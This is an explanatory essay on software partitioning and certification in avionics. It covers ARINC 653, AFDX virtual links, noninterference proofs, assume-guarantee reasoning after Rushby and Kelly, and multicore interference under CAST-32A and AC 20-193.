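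The timer also doesn't help if the kernel's design is faulty. Rushby reports that a kernel flaw on NASA's Magellan spacecraft left a program in a loop that did nothing but reset the timer meant to catch such loops.

### What ARINC 653 adds

Application suppliers need to know what services the operating system will provide, and it helps if the interface to those services is the same on every platform. ARINC 653, an industry standard first published in 1996, defines that interface.

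One way partitioning keeps applications apart is with a fixed schedule. The schedule repeats over a period called the major time frame and gives each partition windows at set points in that period. An application may run several tasks in its own windows, choosing between them by priority. Its supplier can therefore rearrange those tasks without changing any other application's windows.

Ports also keep applications apart. Applications cannot communicate through shared memory. Each one reads and writes its own ports, and the integrator's configuration determines where each port leads. A sampling port holds only the latest message, which suits a regularly updated value such as airspeed. A queuing port keeps messages in order, which suits commands that must not be lost. B's program does not need to contain C's address, and if the configuration has no channel from B to C, B has no port through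 which to reach C.

The third is the health monitor, which responds to errors such as a missed deadline or an illegal memory access. The application can supply an error handler that stops a faulty task. For more serious errors, the system can restart the partition or make it idle, so that none of its tasks run until something outside the partition, such as a platform restart, brings it back. The integrator sets the response to each error in advance. In the overrun above, the health monitor could restart D after its first missed deadline, so that D would not loop in every cycle.

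An operating system can provide all of this and still fail to isolate its partitions. Rapita Systems quotes a warning from ARINC 653 itself: "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning." The standard defines the services that applications can call and how they respond. It assumes a partitioned system underneath but does not set out the full requirements for one or explain how to build it. A test of the interface can confirm that a message sent to a port arrives at the other end, but it would not reveal that a DMA transfer sometimes runs past the end of a window or that the kernel fails to restore a register. The platform developer needs separate evidence to rule out such faults.

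### The aircraft's network

Applications on different computers share a network, and a faulty sender could flood it, a failure engineers call a "babbling idiot". In Rushby's view, the only certain way to prevent this is to route the sender's messages to the network through a component that will not fail for the same reason as the sender. That component also needs its own information about what the sender is allowed to transmit.

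The A380, A350 and 787 use a form of Ethernet called Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX). As Scarduelli, Bourdil and colleagues (2018), in *Time-accurate Middleware for the Virtualization of Communication Protocols*, explain, it replaces the dedicated wires of older aircraft with virtual links. Each virtual link carries data in one direction from one sender to a fixed set of receivers. It has two settings: the largest frame (a single packet of data) that it may carry, from 64 to 1,518 bytes, and the minimum gap between the starts of successive frames. The gap can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 ms. Together the settings limit how much data the link can carry:

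**maximum bandwidth = largest frame size ÷ minimum gap between frames**

One link in their example carries data from a flight management application to a cockpit display, with frames of up to 625 bytes and a gap of 8 ms. A 625-byte frame is 5,000 bits, so one every 8 ms makes 625,000 bits per second, less than 1% of the network's 100 million. The rule in AIM's *AFDX Training* (2010), which divides 1,000 by the gap in milliseconds, also limits this link to 125 frames a second. By adding up such figures for every link on a cable, an integrator can check before the first flight that the links will never exceed the cable's capacity.

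The sending computer's network interface and the first switch on the route both enforce the limits. The interface spaces out the frames, so a flight management program that tried to send one every millisecond would still get only one through every 8 ms. If the interface is faulty, the switch discards any traffic that exceeds the allowance in its own fixed table, which also determines where each link leads. But two applications on the same computer share a cable to the switch, so the computer's operating system must keep each application to its own links.

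The network does not quite meet the Alternative Gold Standard. When several links leave the same computer, a frame on one may have to wait for frames on the others. Scarduelli and colleagues give a limit of 500 microseconds for this variation at the sender, and frames can wait again in the switches. Other applications therefore affect when a message arrives, but only within limits that engineers can calculate. The network also does not guarantee delivery, so the receiving application has to cope with missing frames. Each computer normally sends every frame over two separate networks to make a loss less likely.

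Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection*, a set of slides for a discussion among developers and certifiers, repeats an earlier certification paper's distinction between strict and safe protection. One component is strictly protected from another if nothing the other does can affect its operation, and safely protected if nothing the other does can affect its safety properties. If an application makes a display's data arrive 400 microseconds late, the display is not strictly protected from that application, but it is safely protected if its designers allowed for a 500-microsecond delay. Evidence of safe protection is harder to reuse because it depends on what the receiver can tolerate, and a new receiver may tolerate less.

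### How engineers check it

EASA rests the isolation of functions mostly on three pillars:

- Proper allocation of shared resources, so that applications do not interfere with one another.
- Robust partitioning, which assures the isolation and detects or mitigates any violation of it.
- Fault containment, so that a fault in one application does not spread to others.

In the invented example, the table allocates 12 ms to D, and the timer and the kernel enforce that allocation. Containment also covers what D leaves behind, such as a locked device. A mistake in one pillar can defeat the others. For example, if the table gave D and A the same block of memory, the MMU would let D overwrite A.

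The applicant needs evidence that the partitioning mechanisms work, including an analysis of possible violations. Engineers list everything that partitions share and work out how software in one partition could change, delay or block what another gets from each item. They then identify the mechanism that prevents this and consider what would happen if the mechanism or its configuration were wrong.

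The list is hard to complete because some shared resources are hard to recognize. Rushby described a file system in which every file must have a different name. If A creates a file with a name that B was about to use, B's attempt fails, although A has not touched any of B's files. A and B share the set of available names. Giving each partition its own names would help only if something stopped a faulty program from using another partition's names.

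Fault injection provides further evidence. Engineers load one partition with a program that deliberately misbehaves, such as by writing outside its memory, looping forever, flooding its ports or trying to halt the processor. They then watch a second partition for any change in its results or timing. These tests can expose faults that an analysis on paper would miss. Rushby mentioned reports that programs could halt or hang ordinary commercial processors even from user mode, and one survey listed 102 bugs in various versions of a single Intel processor family up to 1995.

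But a test covers only the cases somebody tried. An engineer who loads a wing to two different weights can reasonably estimate how it bends at a weight in between, whereas a program may work with one value and fail with the next. Rushby therefore wanted mathematical models that cover every case. He also favoured a very small kernel, with most operating system services placed separately inside each partition, so that isolation depends on much less software.

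### What Di Vito proved

The best-known idea for such a model is noninterference, a definition of secrecy from computer security that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982. Roughly, one user does not interfere with another if deleting everything the first user did would not change what the second user sees. Replacing "user" with "application" gives a definition close to the Alternative Gold Standard.

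In *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, Di Vito (1999) adapted the idea to aircraft. His model represents a computer as a set of resources, such as memory locations, that each hold a value. Each command belongs to one application. It reads some resources, computes results and writes them to other resources. The model records the results of every command in order.

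Di Vito then compared two ways of running the same commands. In the shared system, the commands of all the applications run on one computer, mixed together. In the federated system, each application's commands run alone on a computer of their own. Partitioning holds if every application gets the same results both ways:

**A's part of (the results of all commands) = the results of (A's commands alone)**

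Suppose that a location x holds 1. Application A adds 1 to x, application B writes 5 to another location, and A then multiplies x by 3. A's results are 2 and 6, the same as they would be without B's command. If B writes its 5 to x instead, A's results are 2 and 15 on the shared computer, but still 2 and 6 when A runs alone. Partitioning has failed in this second case because B changed A's results.

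The two sides are equal for every application and every possible sequence of commands if each resource belongs to at most one application, these assignments never change, and every command reads and writes only what its application has permission to use. No set of tests could cover every sequence, but Di Vito proved this theorem with PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof. The result therefore does not depend on readers to catch gaps in the argument.

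The theorem covers memory and similar resources but not time, so a system in which D never gave up the processor could satisfy it. It also assumes that applications do not communicate, which is rarely true in an aircraft. The second half of Di Vito's paper addresses communication, and treats protecting each application's own resources separately from protecting the data that the kernel holds while passing messages. Di Vito mentioned two other models from the same period that included scheduling, but neither dealt with communicating applications.

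The more basic limit is that the theorem is about a model. It shows that obeying the access rules is enough to keep applications apart, but not that any particular kernel and MMU enforce those rules. Di Vito left the details of enforcement to each system's design. A platform developer would still have to demonstrate that the real kernel matches the model, including in how it handles registers, interrupts and DMA.

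### What partitioning does not prevent

If B calculates the wrong airspeed but sends it to C in the correct format, at the correct time and through the correct port, partitioning will not stop it. This does not violate either of Rushby's standards, since separate computers with a dedicated wire between them would have delivered the same wrong number. C has to guard against such errors, for example by comparing the value with another source.

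A sender can at least help its receivers recognise old data. Rushby described a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz to attach an expiry time to each value. If an oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the sender guarantees it to within 0.5%, the value is valid for 500 ms. The receiver can then stop using the value when it expires, without any information about the engine. The method assumes that the original sensor reading was correct.

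Spare computers are also still needed in case a shared processor fails. EASA requires isolation to survive hardware failures, but that requirement concerns faults such as one that lets D write into A's memory, which could not happen if A ran on a separate computer.

The designers of these mechanisms were thinking mainly of faults, not attackers, and Rushby worked out several cases where this matters. Suppose A and B take turns using the same area of scratch memory, each starts afresh in every window, and engineers have verified that neither relies on what it finds there. This is acceptable for fault containment, because a correctly working B ignores whatever A left behind, but it doesn't ensure secrecy, because B could read it. Engineers containing faults assume that a program without faults will protect its own operation, while security engineers have to assume that any program may be hostile.

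Fault containment can place stricter demands on timing than security does. An application might leak information by varying how long it takes, and security engineers sometimes add random delays so that the variation can't be measured accurately. On an aircraft computer, those delays would make timing less predictable for every application, which is worse than the leak. Rushby expected strict temporal partitioning to prevent one application from denying service to another, but he thought this still had to be formally proved.

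A defence based on probability is also weaker against an attacker than against a fault. Rushby mentioned that a designer could choose partitions' addresses at random from a very large range, so that a faulty sender would almost never produce the address of a partition it had no permission to contact. But an attacker who has found out the address can use it directly. An applicant that has shown its partitions are robust against faults must therefore still meet the separate security standards that EASA directs it to.

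## Why may evidence about the parts count for the whole?

Partitioning lets a supplier test application A by itself and rely on the results once the other applications are loaded. A certification authority also has to know that the applications are safe together, and they may not be, even if none disturbs another's memory or timing. In *Modular Certification* (2001, slightly revised 2002), Rushby examined whether separate evidence about components could add up to a case for the whole aircraft. He hoped the report would help the committees then working on DO-297.

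He compared two ways of certifying a function X that belongs to an aircraft Y. In the traditional way, the authority considers X and Y as an indivisible whole. In modular certification, engineers would establish the properties of X alone and of Y alone, then combine them in an integration argument. The supplier of X could make its case once and reuse it for every aircraft. A manufacturer choosing between several suppliers would need only a new integration argument for each. This assumes that the integration argument costs less than the traditional one and is no less safe.

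### Concorde's tyres

Engineers design aircraft as components with interfaces between them, and they predict how the aircraft will behave from the properties of the components. Certifying an aircraft the same way is difficult because an interface describes normal operation, while much of certification concerns malfunctions. A malfunction can affect parts of the aircraft to which the component has no interface.

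Rushby's example takes Concorde as Y and its tyres as X. The tyres have a mechanical interface with the runway and a thermal interface with the aircraft, because they are hot when the undercarriage retracts after take-off. A tyre maker can use these interfaces to work out how strong and durable the tyres must be, how well they must disperse water, and what weight, speed and length of take-off run they must withstand. These requirements don't take account of the fuel tanks, but a disintegrating tyre can pierce the tanks in the wing, as happened in a fatal crash in 2000. The same tyre might pose no such hazard on another aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine it on that aircraft, as traditional certification does.

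He concluded that modular certification, "construed in its most general form, is infeasible". A more careful specification of the tyre would have helped only if its author already knew to ask about the tanks.

### A narrower question

The idea has to cover more than software. Suppose X is the program that controls the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Nobody can judge whether that program is safe without considering the reversers.

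Rushby therefore gave up on certifying software separately from the aircraft. In his narrower version, engineers examine each function in the context of its aircraft but rely only on assumptions about the other functions' software. They then have to show that the functions can operate together on shared computers. This requires partitioning, assume-guarantee reasoning, and separate descriptions of normal and abnormal behaviour.

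Partitioning is meant to stop a faulty program from damaging others the way debris from a burst tyre can damage other parts of an aircraft. If it works, a faulty program can harm another only by sending it bad data or by doing its own job wrongly. Tyre makers have no comparable way to confine debris, which is why the narrower version of the argument from parts to whole can work for software even though the general version fails.

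Assume-guarantee reasoning means showing that each part meets its guarantees if the others meet theirs, and then combining the results.

### An engine and its thrust reverser

An engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while the reverser doors are unlatched, because they could blow off, as Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, pointed out. In a simplified version of this case, program E controls the engine and program R controls the reverser. Each has one guarantee:

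- G(E): the engine delivers no more than idle thrust while the doors are unlatched.
- G(R): R requests idle thrust well before it unlatches the doors, and keeps requesting it until they are latched again.

E's developer relies on G(R) because the request is E's only information about the doors. R's developer relies on G(E) because too much thrust could tear off the doors, along with the sensors that show whether they are latched.

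Computer scientists write ⟨p⟩ X ⟨q⟩ to mean that if X is part of a system that satisfies p, the system also satisfies q. E‖R means E and R running together. The argument would then be:

**⟨G(R)⟩ E ⟨G(E)⟩**

**⟨G(E)⟩ R ⟨G(R)⟩**

**therefore ⟨true⟩ E‖R ⟨G(E) and G(R)⟩**

The "true" in the conclusion means that no assumption about the other program remains. Two companies could each prove one of the upper lines, and the conclusion would follow without anyone analysing the combined programs.

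### When circular reasoning is sound

The argument is circular, and in this form it is invalid. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives a short counterexample. Two variables, x and y, start at 0. One program waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, while the other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. Each program guarantees that its own variable will eventually become 1 if the other's does. When the programs run together, they can wait for each other forever, leaving both variables at 0.

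Engineers can't simply forbid mutual dependence, because real systems have it. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for safety-critical networks, the computers need synchronised clocks to agree on which of them belong to the working group, and they need a list of the group's members to synchronise their clocks. Reasoning round by round avoids the circularity, because synchronisation in each round depends on the membership from the round before, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that.

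The computer scientist Ken McMillan devised a rule that uses this idea. Time advances in steps, and the developers of E and R have to prove the following:

- If G(R) has held at every earlier step, G(E) holds now.
- If G(E) has held at every earlier step, G(R) holds now.

At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so each guarantee has to hold without relying on the other. In the example, both do if the doors start latched. Both guarantees then hold at step 1 because they held at step 0, at step 2 because they held at steps 0 and 1, and so on. The argument fails for the waiting programs at step 0, because neither program's variable is guaranteed to ever become 1 unless the other program acts.

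Rushby and his colleagues checked the rule with PVS, the program Di Vito used for his theorem about partitioning. Their first attempt at a proof was long and difficult, but the final one takes only a few lines. The rule is sound, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. It is also incomplete, meaning that some correct systems can't be proved correct with it. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, Namjoshi and Trefler found that several circular rules are incomplete, and presented one that is both sound and complete. For certification, incompleteness is more tolerable than unsoundness. An incomplete rule may force a company to find another argument for a good design, but an unsound one could lead it to approve a bad design even when it has actually proved the premises.

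### Guarantees for failed components

G(R) describes a working reverser controller. Verification aims to show that things work correctly, but certification also has to show that they can't go badly wrong after something else has failed. E's developer therefore needs to know how R behaves after it has failed.

Rushby noted that avionics engineers already design functions to assume little about one another. A reverser controller may use sensor data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data is intact and recent, and does something safe if the data stops or becomes corrupt. Byzantine fault-tolerant algorithms work without any assumptions about the failed components, even if those components behave in ways that appear malicious. Many aircraft functions need some minimal assumption about other functions. For example, the reverser controller may need the engine controller to keep the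 engine under control, but the engine's own certification has to establish that anyway.

Each component therefore has a normal guarantee and one or more abnormal guarantees. A component can offer an abnormal guarantee even if its software isn't trusted to leave other programs' memory alone, because it can have several subcomponents, and partitioning lets them fail independently. For example, if the engine control software fails, a mechanical backup might take over or at least shut the engine down safely.

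For each component, engineers state which internal faults they have considered and which failures of other components. Within those limits they have to establish these properties:

- Safe function: the component performs its own function safely. An engine controller has to control the engine safely under every combination of the stated faults.
- True guarantees: the component always satisfies at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees, so that other developers can rely on them.
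- Controlled failure: a fault in one component does not lead to a worse fault in another.

Rushby's *Beyond Integration* describes an incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 that shows how a false guarantee can do damage. The aircraft had two computers for monitoring fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send its data to the other systems. Both had faults, and the one that the system judged healthier could not send its data. The backup systems did not step in because they relied on the computers' status report, which wrongly indicated that at least one of them was still working. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines lost power, and the crew discovered that they were critically low on fuel and landed in Amsterdam.

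### A cascade of failures

To define controlled failure precisely, Rushby put the guarantees on numbered levels. Normal guarantees are at level 0 and abnormal ones at level 1 or higher, with higher numbers for worse behaviour. Engineers rank each component's internal faults in the same way. They then have to prove, for every level i:

**if a component has internal faults at level i, and every component it interacts with delivers level i or better, then it delivers level i or better**

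E and R could break this rule as follows, in an invented case:

1. A sensor fails, so E sends R an estimate of the thrust instead of a measurement. E is now at level 1.
2. R can't confirm from an estimate that the engine is at idle. It locks the doors shut and stops communicating with E. R is now at level 1.
3. E can't tell whether R has stopped requesting idle thrust or the request has got lost. It holds the engine at idle in case the doors are open, which is level 2.

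A failed sensor has left the aircraft without the use of an engine, perhaps during take-off, even though each response looks cautious on its own. Controlled failure rules out the last step. E's own fault is at level 1 and R still delivers level 1, so E has to stay at level 1. The designers could achieve this by having R report that it has locked the doors, or by giving E a separate door sensor. More generally, Rushby recommended redundant sources of data and self-protection such as time limits and default values.

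The levels also limit the work. Rushby pointed out that the number of combinations of degraded behaviour grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components that can each behave in three ways have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. If those behaviours fall on three levels, engineers need 30 proofs of the condition, one for each component at each level.

### Why control should flow one way

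Cascading failures are easier to prevent if no component has to wait for another. Suppose E sends R its thrust readings, and a designer adds an acknowledgement so that E can repeat any reading R missed. If E waits for the acknowledgement and R has failed, E stops as well, so the extra message has created a new way for a failure to spread.

Rushby concluded that a component should not let another control its progress. He adopted Hermann Kopetz's distinction between composite interfaces, where control flows both ways, and elementary interfaces, where it flows only one way. Data can still flow both ways across an elementary interface. E writes its latest reading and carries on, and R has to work sensibly when it has no recent reading. Readers commonly set a value to zero after using it, so that they can tell next time whether a new one has arrived. A protocol by H. R. Simpson uses four storage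 slots so that the writer and reader never wait for each other and never use the same slot at once.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that tight coupling and complex interactions make systems prone to catastrophe. Rushby suspected that both would show up as excessively complex assumptions and guarantees. If so, when engineers can't state the guarantees simply, the design itself may be too tightly coupled or its interactions too complex, which more documentation won't fix.

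### Finding the right assumptions

Rushby acknowledged a practical weakness of this scheme in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011). If two companies develop components without knowing about each other's work, the assumptions of one component will match the guarantees of the other only through good luck or "unusual prescience". One remedy is to calculate the weakest assumptions under which a component works, so that other developers have to meet only those.

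He demonstrated this on a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. The pair obviously fails if both processors are faulty and produce the same wrong answer. To look for less obvious failures, he used an automated tool that searches for counterexamples, and added an assumption to exclude each one. In one counterexample, neither processor was faulty. The part that distributes the input had sent them different wrong values, and the calculation happened to give the same result for both. Designers can eliminate this case by making the processors send their inputs to the checker along with their results. The tool verified the original design under four assumptions, and engineers could then consider how likely each was to fail.

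The usage domain spares application suppliers some of this guesswork about the platform, but the assumptions one application's developer makes about another application need separate attention. In *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, written for the FAA, Krodel and Romanski (2008) say that all relevant parties should share the assumptions that modules and applications make about one another.

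### Composability and its limits

Composability kept the evidence for A, B and C valid when D joined the invented platform. According to EASA, it lets the developer of an application take credit for work already done on the platform, and lets the integrator take credit for the absence of any effect on the applications already installed. EASA makes an exception for functionally coupled applications, such as E and R.

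Rushby distinguished composability from compositionality, which is the ability to derive a system's properties from those of its components. Because composability does not establish that A, B, C and D are safe together, engineers need an argument about how the applications interact, such as the one about E and R, and an assessment of the aircraft.

DO-297 supports only part of what Rushby wanted. In his slides *Compositional Certification*, which mention DO-297, he wrote that compositional assurance was "not endorsed by any stringent certification regime I am familiar with". He classed DO-297 as a way to build up certification in increments. The initial certification was still of the whole system, and the authorities reserved the right to look inside its components. His 2007 paper added that EUROCAE was proposing to publish the European edition with a foreword by Airbus that "essentially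 repudiates" the guidance. Rushby found the foreword hard to interpret but thought Airbus wanted a more compositional approach.

The authorities had good reason to be cautious. Partitioning can remove unintended interaction through shared computers, but programs also interact through the machinery they control. Nobody could discover the need for an idle-thrust request by studying the data that E and R exchange, because the need arises from what thrust does to an unlatched door. Concorde's tyres posed the same problem. Rushby thought engineers could deal with it by including the engine, the reverser and their surroundings in the analysis, using mathematical models that combine discrete program steps with continuous physical quantities, but he said this needed more work. His summary elsewhere was that compositional assurance "may not be fully achievable".

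A few years later, the FAA's acceptance letters went somewhat further than the practice he described. His objection therefore holds for the whole aircraft, but less strongly for individual components.

### Modular safety cases

Another approach is to divide up the argument for safety. A safety case sets out the claims a system must satisfy, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. A traditional safety case covers one system in one fixed configuration. Bate and Kelly observed in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* that this cancels the flexibility shared computers are supposed to provide, because each new configuration needs a new case.

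Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed building a safety case from modules. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it supports, its evidence, the context in which its argument holds, and anything it needs from other modules. Engineers can combine two modules if one supports a claim that the other needs and their evidence and contexts are consistent. For example, a module that assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C conflicts with one that assumes 20 to 30°C, even if the argument in each is correct.

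Kelly sketched a case for a shared avionics system with two applications, A and B. Most of its 14 modules concern the platform, and engineers would ideally establish these once, for every possible set of applications. If a supplier rewrites A but preserves the interface of A's module, the other 13 modules stay the same. If the integrator adds a third application, the case needs one new module and changes to the modules on interactions and on the specific configuration, but the other 12 stay the same. A change to the platform's memory management could affect nearly everything. These predictions come from an illustrative design, so they don't show how much work an aircraft project would save.

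Kelly held that an argument written once and reused cannot cover intentional interactions between applications, because these depend on which applications are present. If application B sends a value to application A, engineers can reuse the argument that the network delivers the value intact, but they need a new argument about what happens if B sends the wrong value.

Some hazards arise from interactions between applications. In a template safety argument by C. H. Pygott, which Kelly reproduced, a system replaces failed processors automatically. An application that starts quickly might report a slower one as failed because the slower one has not yet begun to communicate. The system could then use up much of its spare capacity before anything has broken. An application that supplies data to the engine manager might also shut down early and leave the engine manager running without that data.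 In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby warned of such "unintended consequences of intended interaction channels".

### Seven conditions

No single document lists everything on which the method rests. Drawing together DO-297, the authorities' guidance and the arguments of Rushby and Kelly gives seven conditions:

1. Something outside the applications enforces their isolation. It has to keep working when an application fails, because a failed application can't be trusted to restrain itself.
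2. The developers declare every interface completely. This includes the ways in which components affect one another through the equipment they control, as well as the data they exchange.
3. The developers specify how each component behaves in failure as well as in normal working. Other developers can then design for a neighbour's failure and show that it will not set off a cascade.
4. The usage domain is exhaustive, and users can check that they comply with it. A condition that nobody can check offers little protection.
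5. The configuration is fixed, and somebody assesses the effect of every change before it takes effect. This can be a large task: Rushby reported in 2007 that one aircraft system's configuration data could run to 50,000 lines.
6. Somebody assesses the hazards of the combination for the system as a whole. Sound evidence about each component does not make this unnecessary, since correct components can still be dangerous together.
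7. One applicant is answerable for the whole, however many suppliers contribute evidence.

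## Where has isolation fallen short in aircraft?

Separate acceptance depends above all on a platform that keeps its applications apart, and platforms have fallen short of this in two ways. On a multicore processor, an application can slow down others running at the same time, even if it stays within its own memory and time window. Aircraft in service have also had defects in the shared platform itself, which put many functions at risk at once even though no application was at fault.

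### Several cores at once

A core is the part of a processor that executes a program. The platform in the invented example has only one, so applications A, B, C and D take turns. A multicore processor has several cores on one chip and can run several applications at once. According to CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), avionics suppliers want these processors because they are much faster and because many single-core processors are likely to become obsolete. CAST, the Certification Authorities Software Team, was a group of officials from certification authorities in the Americas, Europe and Asia.

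DO-297 appeared in 2005, before multicore processors were used in avionics. Rapita Systems notes that DO-178C and ARINC 653 were also written with single-core processors in mind.

The cores share much of the rest of the chip. Each core usually has a small private cache, which holds copies of recently used data for fast access, and all the cores share a larger one. If neither cache holds what a program needs, the request travels over an interconnect to the memory controller, which fetches the data from main memory. When several cores send requests at once, some requests have to wait. The MMU still blocks access to other partitions' memory, and the timer still ends each window on schedule, but an application that spends more of its window waiting for memory gets less done.

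Suppose the invented platform gets a four-core processor, with D on one core and A, B and C on the others. D's supplier has measured a worst case of 12 ms with the other cores idle, made up of 9 ms calculating and 3 ms waiting for memory. If requests from A, B and C make each of D's memory accesses take three times as long, D needs 9 + (3 × 3) = 18 ms. The timer still stops it after 12 ms, with a third of the work left to do.

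In this case the evidence from D's supplier is wrong even though no application has broken a rule. The supplier had to establish D's worst-case execution time, which is the longest D can take to run on the flight computer. On one core this time depends on D and the platform, but on several cores it also depends on what the other applications are doing, and D's supplier may know nothing about them.

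Programs that exchange no data can still interfere with each other through a shared interconnect, and this can affect more than speed. The FAA's current guidance, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), warns that overloading the interconnect can disrupt transfers and that sharing it can change their order.

### Measured slowdowns

*Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) describes how engineers can measure interference between processor cores. Both authors work for Rapita Systems, whose tools include interference generators, small programs that each use one shared resource as heavily as possible. In an example on an NXP T2080 processor, a generator that constantly accesses main memory runs first alone and then alongside three more on other cores. If the cores interfere through memory, the first generator takes longer in the second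 run, its running time becomes less predictable, or both.

The largest slowdown VanderLeest and Thompson cite is 300-fold, which Bechtel and Yun produced in 2019 with a finely tuned attack on one structure in a shared cache. At that rate, D's 12 ms would become 3.6 seconds. The attack was written to do as much damage as possible, so the figure doesn't show how much two ordinary flight programs slow each other. But because such a slowdown is possible, an authority can't assume a modest margin will cover every case. VanderLeest and Thompson add that in the extreme case a multicore processor could perform worse than a single core.

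More recent work has looked at which programs suffer most. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, used a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap general-purpose computer with four Cortex-A72 cores. Each core has its own 32-kilobyte data cache, and all four share a cache of 1 megabyte. The researchers ran benchmark programs alone and then against programs that overloaded either part of the shared cache or the route to main memory, 100 times in each condition. They expressed the result as a ratio:

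**slowdown = running time with interference ÷ running time alone**

For D in the invented case, this is 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5.

Their main test program multiplies an N × K matrix by a K × M matrix. They held two of these dimensions at 32 and increased the third from 64 to more than 4,096. A large K led to far more accesses to the shared cache than a large N or M, and another core can interfere with each access. The same program's exposure to interference can therefore vary with the shape of its data. A supplier that measures a slowdown with one set of inputs can't assume it will be the same with another.

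Khelassi and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict the slowdown from a program's instructions. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 72% after they rewarded it for focusing on the code that uses the shared cache most. In the matrix tests, it never underestimated the slowdown. The model could help a supplier find vulnerable code, but a certification authority needs a limit on the slowdown that holds for every program and every run.

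Developers can calculate worst-case execution time instead of measuring it. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) does this for small benchmark programs, including a binary search and a sorting routine. It reports the interference and the total worst-case time separately for each program that might be running on the other core. These results are useful to an integrator who knows every application, but less useful to a supplier that has to finish its own work before it knows what the other applications will be.

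### Channels that are hard to find

An interference channel is a shared hardware resource through which software on one core can affect software on another. Engineers can find most of these channels on a block diagram of the chip, but some are less obvious.

Khelassi and colleagues found that on their processor, one core can affect another core's private cache, even though only one core uses each private cache. Everything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core's data pushes an item out of the shared cache, the item may disappear from the private cache too. The hardware also keeps copies of the same data consistent, so a change made by one core can invalidate a copy in another core's cache.

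Tests on an otherwise idle processor can miss an interference channel. VanderLeest and Thompson describe a program that fits entirely in the shared cache when it runs alone, so it never fetches from main memory. Once other applications start, they push its data out of the cache, and it begins to depend on main memory. A tester who had only run the program alone might conclude that contention for main memory is irrelevant to it.

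They also report that in a customer's project with eight cores, the whole operating system stalled when engineers started a cache interference generator on one particular core, and didn't recover until they stopped it. An application that behaved the same way in flight would have stopped everything on that processor, even though it used only its own core and a cache it was entitled to use.

Poor documentation is a further obstacle. Processors can contain undocumented resources, and the documents that exist contain errors. A chip's counters for cache and memory use often count the wrong thing or don't count at all, because manufacturers treat them as debugging aids. Khelassi and colleagues had to represent their chip's graphics processor as a single block, partly because they had so little information about it.

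VanderLeest and Thompson advise against a requirement such as "the multicore platform shall have bounded interference". To show that a platform meets it, engineers would have to test every pattern of access to every combination of resources, including ones they don't know about. They prefer a requirement that limits how much a given program is affected through the channels that analysis has identified as significant. Engineers can meet this requirement, but it doesn't cover channels that the analysis missed or wrongly judged insignificant. The same difficulty arose on single-core platforms, and Rushby gave the example of a shared set of file names. On a multicore chip, more of the sharing takes place inside hardware that the platform developer did not design.

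Even a complete list does not show how the effects combine. In an example from VanderLeest and Thompson, contention for one resource adds 5% to a program's worst case and contention for another adds 7%. A 7% margin is enough if the cores reach the two resources by independent routes, but if both resources are on a common bus, the margin may have to be 12%, or more if the combined traffic causes timeouts. Finding a reliable way to add up such effects was still future work.

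### What the authorities ask for

CAST published a first paper on these problems in 2014 and replaced it with CAST-32A in November 2016. CAST-32A was never official policy. It described approaches that authorities had accepted in projects and set objectives for applicants to meet. EASA turned it into formal guidance in Europe with *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA followed with the nearly identical AC 20-193 on 8 January 2024. Neither is compulsory, but applicants who take a different approach have to persuade the authority that their alternative is equivalent.

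The guidance applies when two or more cores are active and the processor or any of its software is Level A, B or C. It exempts cores that run the same program in lockstep so the system can compare their results. It also exempts cores connected only by conventional avionics data buses, because they don't share the memory or caches that cause interference between cores.

The central requirement has three steps:

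1. Identify the interference channels that could affect the applications. If the applicant discovers another one later, at any time in the project, it has to treat it in the same way.
2. Mitigate the interference, for example by dividing up a shared cache. A channel that cannot affect the applications in the final configuration needs no mitigation.
3. Verify that the mitigation works.

For Levels A and B, the applicant also has to show that the applications' combined worst-case demands, with everything running, never exceed what the processor and its interconnect can supply. The applicant has to identify what could fail inside the processor and provide a way to handle it. This may include a "safety net", a protective mechanism outside the processor that works without knowing why the processor malfunctioned.

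The FAA prefers tests on the real processor to simulations, which are less likely to reproduce interference because it arises in mechanisms that chip makers keep confidential. The FAA also assumes that each application stays on the core it received at start-up, so its guidance doesn't cover operating systems that move programs between cores in flight. An applicant may still be able to justify switching among a few configurations that it has qualified in advance. The guidance doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading either, in which one physical core runs several programs at once, because the FAA considers that industry and the authorities have too little experience with it.

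### With and without robust partitioning

How much an applicant can verify separately depends on the platform. If the applicant has shown that the platform provides robust partitioning of both resources and time, each supplier may test its application and determine its worst-case execution time without running the others on the other cores. On any other multicore platform, separate testing is acceptable only where the applicant has mitigated the interference or the design prevents it.

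| | Robust partitioning shown | Robust partitioning not shown, interference remains |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an application | Alone on the processor | With all the software running in the final configuration |
| Finding its worst-case time | Alone on the processor | By analysis, then confirmed by test with all the software running |

Using the right-hand column loses much of the benefit of DO-297. D's supplier could not finish until A, B and C were final. Adding D would also change the configuration in which the suppliers of A, B and C had tested their programs, so those tests would no longer be representative. An applicant can skip the interference analysis for Level C software that does not need robust partitioning, but the FAA then requires the applicant to use the right-hand column for everything.

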